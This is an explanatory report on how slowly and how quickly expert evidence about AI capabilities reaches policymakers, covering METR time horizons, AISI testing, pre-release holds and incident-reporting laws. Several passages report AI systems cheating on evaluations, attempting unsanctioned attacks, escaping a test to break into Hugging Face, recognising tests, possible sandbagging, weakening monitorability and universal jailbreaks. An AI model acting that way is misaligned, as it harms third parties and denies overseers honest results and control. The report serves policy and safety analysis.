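# Fast Expert Reporting on AI Capabilities for Policymakers

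## Why expert assessments of AI reach policymakers late

Fast expert reporting on AI capabilities tells governments what current AI systems can do within weeks or months of the evidence appearing, rather than a year or more later. It includes laboratory tests of new models, reports that developers owe to regulators, quick reviews of the research literature, short updates between editions of a longer report, briefs on single events, and formal alerts. Governments began building these arrangements after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where world leaders asked for a shared evidence base on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. That request led to the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published its second edition in February. The Independent International Scientific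 Panel on AI (2026), a body of forty experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, published a preliminary report in July.

Ordinary scientific assessment works well for things that don't change. A drug that chemists made in 2020 is the same drug in 2026, so a careful review of its effects loses little by taking two years. But developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have often replaced a model by the time a study of it appears.

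Officials need to know what the newest AI models can do, how reliably they can do it, how fast that is changing, and whether the public needs protection from any of these abilities. The need for protection is usually the urgent question. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Biosecurity officials had good reason to want to know about that doubt in the month it arose, well before anyone could settle it.

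According to the UN panel, most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to follow rapid technological change, and government experts mainly receive the testing data that developers choose to share. Most governments therefore depend on others to gather, judge and pass on the evidence about AI.

### The evidence dilemma

Both international reports describe the policymaker's position as an "evidence dilemma". Bengio and colleagues write that AI systems gain capabilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave society open to serious harm. The UN panel focuses almost entirely on the danger of waiting, which is that the evidence policymakers need for consequential decisions may not exist until it is too late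 to decide. The panel lists possible remedies, including continuous measurement of systems after release, and judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

Faster reporting reduces only part of the delay. Some evidence is late because it does not exist yet. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, point out that effects on productivity and revenue take time to appear, and that researchers then need more time to collect and analyse the data. Changes in publishing practice cannot shorten that wait. Other evidence already exists on a developer's servers, in a testing group's files or in a preprint, but has not reached the policymakers who need it. Institutions can shorten that delay. Getting a result sooner does not make it stronger, though, so a government that receives evidence earlier will more often have to act on weak evidence.

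### Where the time goes

The path of one well-known finding shows how the delay builds up. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, measures the length of the software tasks an AI agent can complete by how long they would take a skilled person.

The delay starts inside the company, which works with a model before outsiders can. Anthropic gave METR's staff unusually early access from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its conclusions on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Using Anthropic's own benchmark index, METR put the acceleration at 1.9 times. Anthropic had earlier published 1.7 times, and METR's figure was higher because it included models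 that the company had not yet released. Anyone working from public models alone would have had the lower number. METR's report was fast but less transparent, because Anthropic had the right to redact confidential material and, by METR's account, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

Testing comes next. For one model METR makes about 1,000 runs, six on each task, and in theory a day is enough. In practice, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the work takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to set up access and choose the software that gives the model its tools. Then infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and several people must check suspicious runs for cheating. Some models never get this far: METR listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent releases without a measurement. Money is apparently not the main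 constraint. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has described a struggle to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

Academic publication adds months. METR released the paper that introduced its measure in March 2025, with a headline result of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The refereed version, Kwa, West and colleagues' *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, is in the proceedings of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that met that December. Its headline result is around 110 minutes for o3. The team had updated the paper, but it was out of date again by the time of the conference, because METR had added GPT-5 to its website in August, at about two hours and 17 minutes. Anyone could read the preprint throughout, though without the referees' check, so only readers who insist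 on refereed work had to wait for the conference version.

Report writers then have to consider the finding alongside hundreds of others. For the 2026 International AI Safety Report, the planning phase alone ran from February to July 2025. A team of more than 30 people wrote drafts, which outside specialists read. A consolidated draft then went to nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups, and the writers worked through their comments. Some bodies also need agreement among their members before they can publish. The UN panel's text, for example, is based on a broad consensus of all forty members.

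Before that second edition came out, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had concluded that the field moves "far too fast for a single annual report", so they published a short interim update. Part of their evidence was that the best systems' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from over 100 fields, had risen from about 5 to about 25 per cent during 2025.

Finally, policymakers read a report when they have an occasion to, which may be months after publication. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, five days before the UN meeting in Geneva that it was to inform. The next annual report is due to inform a meeting in New York in May 2027. An official who consults the July report in April 2027 will be relying on a nine-month-old text, unless one of the panel's shorter briefs has covered the point by then.

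Testing takes weeks, while peer review and synthesis take months. The longest delay can be the wait between editions, when the experts who wrote the last report may have newer evidence but no scheduled way to share it with policymakers.

### Time horizon

To say how much a late report misleads, one needs a measure of capability that has moved steadily enough to extrapolate. METR's is the usual choice. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length; for the rest it relies on estimates. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task,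 the fitted probability of success has the form

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon, since *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The 80 per cent horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 0.8.

A two-hour horizon refers to the time a person needs for a task, which is easy to mistake for the time the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. With GPT-5, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

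Across models from 2019 to 2025, the 50 per cent horizon doubled about every seven months. The doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 4.3 months (131 days), compared with 5.4 months (165 days) on the older set. The UN panel quotes a range of four to seven months. METR's latest round, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

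### The arithmetic of staleness

Suppose that a report stops taking in evidence *L* months before publication. This is its production lag. Suppose also that the next report follows *T* months after the first, which is the reporting interval. On publication day the evidence in the newest available report is *L* months old. On the eve of the next edition it is *L* + *T* months old. Someone who consults the report on a random day will find evidence that is, on average, *L* + *T*/2 months old. If the quantity in question doubles every *d* months, the report understates it by a factor of

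2^(age/*d*)

The table compares a yearly report that has a three-month lag with an update every four months that has a one-month lag. The left-hand columns use a doubling time of *d* = 4.6 months, which lies between METR's two estimates for the period since 2023. The right-hand columns use a slower doubling time of seven months.

| | Age of evidence: average / worst | Understated by, *d* = 4.6: average / worst | Understated by, *d* = 7: average / worst |
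|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly report (*L* = 3, *T* = 12) | 9 / 15 months | 3.9 / 9.6 times | 2.4 / 4.4 times |
| Four-monthly update (*L* = 1, *T* = 4) | 3 / 5 months | 1.6 / 2.1 times | 1.3 / 1.6 times |

If the yearly report puts agents at two-hour tasks, they can manage nearly eight-hour tasks by the time its typical reader sees it, and nineteen-hour tasks by the time its last reader does, just before the next edition. With METR's doubling time of 4.3 months instead of 4.6, agents could manage tasks about 4.3 times as long as reported when the typical reader sees the report, and about 11 times as long when the last reader does.

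These lags are assumed for the example, and real ones vary. The "average" factors also slightly understate the yearly report's error, because they give the error at the average age. The error grows faster as the year goes on, so its mean over the year is higher, about 4.4. The formula measures age from the evidence cut-off, the date after which new findings no longer enter the report. A result that was already three months old on that date, because a journal or a testing queue had delayed it, is out by a further factor of 1.6.

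The formula also shows that cutting a month from the production lag lowers the average age by a full month, twice as much as cutting a month from the interval between reports. But the lag has far fewer months to cut. Shortening a yearly report's lag from three months to one reduces its average error from 3.9 to 2.9 times. Keeping the three-month lag and publishing every four months reduces it to 2.1 times.

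### How far one trend can stand for the rest

All of this depends on the doubling time, which has held up fairly well. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's stronger human testers may also have taken on the harder tasks, which could bias both the horizons and the doubling time, and the public data are not enough to test this.

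For the newest models, measurement error can be as large as any error caused by delay. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, a wider gap than the yearly report's worst-case error. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little basis for an upper bound, and in May 2026 it added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Even an up-to-date report may therefore leave a minister unsure whether an agent can do a day's work or a week's.

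The figure "3.9 times" also doesn't mean 3.9 times more capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in step with the logarithm of the time humans need. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

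METR's original trend describes self-contained tasks whose answers a computer can check. In other domains METR has found similar exponential trends, but at very different levels. Models do worse on tasks that call for judgement. In the November 2026 round, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful; models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports.

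Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real work than the METR trend implies, and that the gap is widening. On Naam's reading, OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support Naam's claim that horizons on real work are shorter than the trend implies. In October the company's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and success ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

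The same figures support Naam less on the rate of growth. In March the agents completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and by October they completed 35 per cent of tasks twice as long. At that modest success rate, the length of task they could complete had more than doubled in seven months. Naam may well be right about high reliability, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to hand over a job. But even on this messier evidence, a yearly report would fall well behind on what agents can sometimes do, and occasional success can be enough for misuse.

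So the factors in the table are best applied only to what METR measures, which is software work with checkable answers. A yearly report may be badly wrong about such work while still being nearly right about tasks that require judgement.

### A statement overtaken: ARC-AGI-3

Some measures stay near zero and then jump, instead of doubling. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, puts an AI agent into a series of unfamiliar turn-based environments without instructions. The agent has to explore, work out the goal and reach it efficiently, and is scored by comparing its actions with those of people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper introducing the test, reported that people could solve every environment, while frontier systems scored below 1 per cent as of March 2026.

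On 3 September the foundation published a score of 62.7 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, in a run that cost about $26,000. The run used the foundation's Standard harness, the software that presents the test to the model and carries out the model's moves. This harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). With a "Provider Adapter", a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, the same model scored 99.9 per cent. OpenAI's announcement highlighted the higher score, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation also had to revise five metrics after the launch (Constantin, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, 2026).

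Faisal (2026) notes in *ARC Prize 2026* that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100 per cent in November, again only with the adapter. The September score on the Standard harness is safer to compare with the launch result, because OpenAI did not shape the set-up. Even on that basis, frontier systems rose from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in about six months.

Both schedules in the table would have worked badly in this case. A yearly report with a cut-off at the end of March would have come out at the end of June with the figure "below 1 per cent", and would have remained the newest edition until June 2027. The four-monthly update would have stopped taking new evidence at the end of July and come out at the end of August, a few days before the September result, so its readers would not have learned of that result until the end of December.

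## Testing by governments and independent groups

A tester with access to a new model can measure what it does within days or weeks, long before anyone publishes an academic paper about it. The UK founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 with the mission of minimising surprise from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, according to the government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. Now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), it is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has tested more than 30 frontier models. AISI neither approves nor bans models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* points out. It can affect a release only through what it tells developers and officials.

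### How a government test works

Testers first need access to a model. AISI said in October 2024 that it focuses on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, and companies hold most of these. The company provides a checkpoint, which is a saved version of the model, and the testers send it tasks through an API, the interface that other software uses to reach the model. Sometimes they do this before the model is public, which is called pre-release testing. The checkpoint may have different safeguards from the public version, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Safeguards matter because when a model refuses a dangerous question, testers can't tell whether it could have answered.

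Testers then choose the tasks. The simplest are question sets that software can mark. AISI keeps two private sets, in biology and chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on topics such as experiment design and laboratory technique. Other tasks ask the model to write a full laboratory protocol, or to act as an agent in a "cyber range", a network of computers that imitates the target of an attack. The slowest tests involve people. In one, non-experts tried to write a protocol for recovering a virus. Their odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with frontier models as with only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Testers can rerun a question set on every new model, but they need new volunteers each time they repeat a study like this.

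AISI usually runs a model on each task ten times and averages the success rates. The standard error of this average is *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the spread of success rates between tasks and *n* is the number of tasks. If *s* is 0.4, the standard error is about 2.4 percentage points for a set of 280 questions, but 16 for a set of six long tasks. Running the same six tasks more times would do little to reduce it.

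A model's raw score means little without a human comparison. People with doctorates or equivalent professional experience scored 38 per cent on AISI's biology questions and 48 per cent on its chemistry questions, so a model that scores 60 per cent is well ahead of them. For cyber tasks, AISI times human experts or asks them how long the work would take.

AISI then shares the results privately. Developers can use them to strengthen their safeguards before a wider release. AISI names the rest of the UK government, the US government and national security partners as its main government audience.

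Testers publish a summary last, if they publish one at all. In February 2024 the trade association techUK (2024) reported that AISI would keep detailed results and methods private to prevent manipulation. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to answer them. For two years AISI shared its findings mainly within government and with AI companies, though it published some early results, including a snapshot in May 2024 and tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year.

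### The first Frontier AI Trends Report

That changed in December 2025 because, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, development was moving so fast that the public needed to see the evidence too. Some of the report's main numbers follow.

| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% |
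| Success on software tasks that take an expert at least an hour | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% |
| Success on 11 simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% for two models |
| Score on biology questions, relative to experts | 40% below (2022) | 60% above |
| Expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a model released six months later |

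A universal jailbreak is a technique that defeats a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. AISI found one for every system it tested, so the last row shows only that safeguards take longer to break, at least in the best-defended area. Experts scored 38 per cent, so "60 per cent above" means a score of about 61 per cent, with many answers still wrong.

AISI's December 2025 report covered models released up to October, a short lag of about two months, but parts of it still became outdated quickly. AISI wrote in the report that models struggled in cyber ranges, with low success rates on the second and third of nine targets in one range. By May 2026, it had seen a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview complete both of its ranges, although these may not have been the ones described in the report. AISI said it aimed to publish regular editions but gave no date for the next.

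### Faster reports on single models

Between editions, AISI publishes short posts, some about a single model. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), issued a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed US models in cyber capability. In September, AISI reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models.

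AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, is the most useful of these posts for tracking the speed of progress. It applies METR's time-horizon method to hacking tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a self-contained system. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. With a success threshold of 80 per cent and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task (tokens are the small chunks of text a model reads and writes), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

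AISI chose the fixed budget so that it could compare models over time, and it accepts that the budget understates what they can do. In its cyber ranges, it allows up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the fixed budget, and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Recent models gain most from a larger budget, so the fixed budget may also hide some of their improvement over earlier models.

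In November 2025 AISI estimated that the cyber horizon doubled every eight months, at either a 50 or an 80 per cent threshold. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. Over a year, task length would grow 2.8 times at the slower rate and 5.9 times at the faster one. AISI did not publish the February estimate until May. By then Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both far exceeded the trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

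GPT-5.5 succeeded on every attempt at five of the six tasks that AISI estimated would take more than eight hours, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. It also completed "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, in three of ten attempts, while the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it in six of ten. That checkpoint did better than the version AISI had tested earlier, so a report on a named model can go out of date even when no new model has appeared.

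The 4.7 months looks reliable as a rough estimate. Leaving out any single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's separate software data. The horizons of the newest models look unreliable because they depend on those six long tasks, few of which have human timings. The ranges imitate small, undefended networks where the attacker already has a way in, so success on them is little evidence that a model could break into a well-defended bank.

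AISI can also use its tests to check its own forecasts. In May 2026 it warned that AI systems might become harder to oversee. It then used its pre-release tests to track the properties that allow a monitor, often another AI model, to catch an agent doing something undesirable. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on 2 December that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. Officials got these measurements less than seven months after the warning.

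### How the US government gained time for testing

Pre-release tests are of little use if the results arrive after the release. In the summer of 2026, the US government therefore made two developers hold their releases until the test results were in.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* reports that three days later the US government issued a directive barring non-US citizens from using the model, on national security grounds. Anthropic could not separate citizens from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. Amazon had reportedly tested the model after its public release and found a jailbreak that let it search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic worked with the government on a system to detect and block such attempts, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

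The government stepped in earlier with OpenAI's GPT-5.6. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the model to a preview for around 20 companies at the government's request, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). CAISI ran additional safety tests, and the Commerce Department then approved the launch, according to the newsletter *GPT-5.6 will see a wider release this week*. OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July (Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026)).

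The limited preview lasted 13 days. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model, so the preview was roughly long enough for one round of tests but too short for a study with human volunteers. In its tests, AISI found universal jailbreaks for the model's cyber capabilities "within hours", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*. OpenAI says it dealt with them before the public release.

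In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that pre-release testing achieves little if the testers cannot verify that a model is safe and the company can ignore them. The June interventions addressed the second objection, at least for two models. The first still stands, because two weeks of testing can reveal a weakness but can't show that none remain.

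The companies objected to the way it was done. Anthropic described the jailbreak in Fable 5 as narrow and asked for consistent standards on how serious a jailbreak has to be. OpenAI said that this kind of government access should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including cyber defenders. OpenAI also asked for a repeatable process, which would help the testers too, because CAISI cannot plan its staffing or know in advance how many days it will have when requests are made model by model.

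### Public trackers and quick outside analysis

Officials without access to private briefings can follow public trackers. One of the best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. It uses results from many benchmarks to estimate a single ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each benchmark, so models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI can add new results as they come out, without waiting for a yearly edition.

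A minister can safely conclude from the index that one model is generally ahead of another, but not that it is "twice as capable", because the modelling assumptions determine the size of the steps between scores. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as a step from 85 to 100.

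The index is better suited to showing a change of pace, though this use is also open to dispute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. One of its four measures, based on a coding test called WeirdML, showed no speed-up. That test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argued in November 2026 that the industry-wide acceleration of 2024 was really an acceleration at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's models had a similar doubling of pace in late 2025. On this reading, the acceleration METR found at Anthropic may reflect the same shift to reasoning models, made later. That would make it weaker evidence that AI is speeding up its own development.

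Outside groups can also interpret company data quickly. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* disclosed how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which they learn from a very large body of data and before later training shapes their behaviour. The measure is log-perplexity, also called loss:

loss = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens. A lower loss is better. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while recent models are below 0.8. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 40 per cent for GPT-4 and at least 45 per cent for recent models.

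Two days later, METR published its analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures for 13 models tested on unseen code from the company's own codebase. Loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. In relative terms, the typical probability of the right token had been growing by about 2 per cent a year before the change and by about 17 per cent a year after it.

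Critics soon offered less dramatic interpretations. gw (2026) wrote in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the bend in the curve fits the point when it fixed the problem and released the accumulated progress at once. The blogger thezvi noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that there were few test data and that OpenAI had changed how it splits text into tokens, perhaps without correcting for the change. thezvi also pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, though they are almost three years apart. Anyone relying on loss alone would have seen almost no progress in the period when reasoning models arrived.

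*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, included Anthropic's loss curve and argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The next day, METR hypothesised that differences in how well models use additional output could explain why loss had broken its trend while the Epoch index had not. METR had reviewed the note containing this hypothesis less thoroughly than its usual reports (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026).

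The exchange took 13 days, from the first data to METR's reconsideration, and journal peer review would probably not have been faster. But the criticism was scattered across blogs and forum threads. An official who saw only "seven times faster" would have had a poor understanding of what the figure meant, even though it was calculated correctly.

### Where tests fall short as evidence

Models can become too capable for a test to measure before anyone has built a harder one. The longest task in AISI's cyber suite takes an expert 12 hours, and without the token cap, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. In the title of METR's November round, Kinniment and colleagues describe capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Replacement tasks take time to develop, partly because someone has to pay experts to spend days on each one to get a human comparison.

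A low score may also mean that the testers did not try hard enough. AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one model, including its instructions and tools, and the success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also needed only about 13 per cent as many tokens as the original to reach a 25 per cent success rate. AISI does not always do this work, often cannot fine-tune the models, and says that it may be underestimating what they can do. A fast report is especially prone to this error, because two weeks is about as long as the whole hold on GPT-5.6. Readers should therefore treat a model's failure at a task as a provisional finding, much less firm than a success.

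Evaluators also need to check successes. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6, cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. A passing result can mislead even when the model didn't cheat. METR found that software project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code that passes a popular automated test.

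Giving agents more freedom would make tests more realistic but also riskier. During a routine AISI cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI has since tightened the security of its evaluations.

Models that recognise a test may behave differently in it. METR examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as intended) and 36 tests of capability, and reported in November 2026 that recent models increasingly distinguish alignment tests from capability tests, often because a scene looks fake or a temptation looks planted. This weakens alignment tests first. It would also weaken capability tests if models began "sandbagging", or deliberately underperforming. AISI searched the models' written reasoning in more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests and found no model reasoning about intending to sandbag, although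 a few noticed the evaluation and acted differently. Taylor and colleagues have since found that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, so finding no such reasoning would be less reassuring today.

Most tests of the leading models also depend on the goodwill of the companies that make them. AISI's collaborations with OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary. METR takes no money from the major AI companies but gets free computing credits from them, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. A tester that annoys a developer may lose early access to its next model, so both groups have reason to be tactful, though neither is known to have softened a finding because of it. Testers don't need a company's cooperation to study open-weight models, which anyone can download. In 2026 AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber performance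 of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Testing open models gives governments a rough idea of how soon a capability will be available to people whose access no company can cut off.

Those who most need a result may never see it. AISI names no models or companies in the Trends Report and withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. It has good reasons, since the details could help an attacker, but a government that isn't an AISI partner cannot tell from the report which product to worry about. Companies can withhold even more. METR concluded in November that it saw no bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. Officials therefore have the conclusion but cannot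 check it.

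## What developers must report, and how soon

Developers learn what a new model can do, and how it goes wrong, before anyone outside the company. Governments that rely on voluntary access find out only when a company chooses to tell them. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have therefore passed laws that require some reports.

### The legal duties

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, though some of its duties start a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

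New York and Illinois took over California's main definitions almost word for word. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" one also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output), or their alteration or theft, if this leads to death or bodily injury
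- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

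The threshold for reporting is high enough that a developer would not have to report the theft of a model's weights if nobody got hurt. Only deception by a model can trigger a report before serious harm occurs.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and a single death can count as a serious incident. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, sets specific deadlines. Signatories send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione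 europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures |
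| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief or determination | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Without undue delay (2 to 15 days under the Code) |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
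| What becomes public | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2029; redacted audit reports | No duty to publish incident reports |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell the appropriate authority, such as the police.

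Smaller frontier developers must report incidents, but they face no fine under these laws for failing to do so, because the state fines apply only to large developers. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million fine is about 0.2 per cent of revenue, while the EU maximum would be at least €15 million.

The difference between 15 days and 72 hours may also matter less than it seems, because the deadline runs only from when the developer learns of an incident. In 2026 unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Küsters recounts in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that OpenAI's monitoring missed the behaviour, which came to light about two months later through an unrelated outage. After a delay like that, officials would receive a report about 75 days after the incident under a 15-day deadline, and about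 63 days after it under a 72-hour deadline. Better monitoring inside the company would save far more time than a tighter deadline.

Policymakers outside the receiving agency may wait much longer. All three states exempt incident reports from their public-records laws. An incident that California's emergency office reviews in January 2027, after its first yearly summary, would normally appear in the January 2028 summary, without the company's name. Officials may pass a report on sooner. California's law lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies as possible recipients, but not foreign governments or international scientific panels.

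### Capability jumps without an incident

Suppose a developer finds in January that its newest model can do a kind of hacking that no earlier model could. If nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived anyone, none of the incident deadlines applies.
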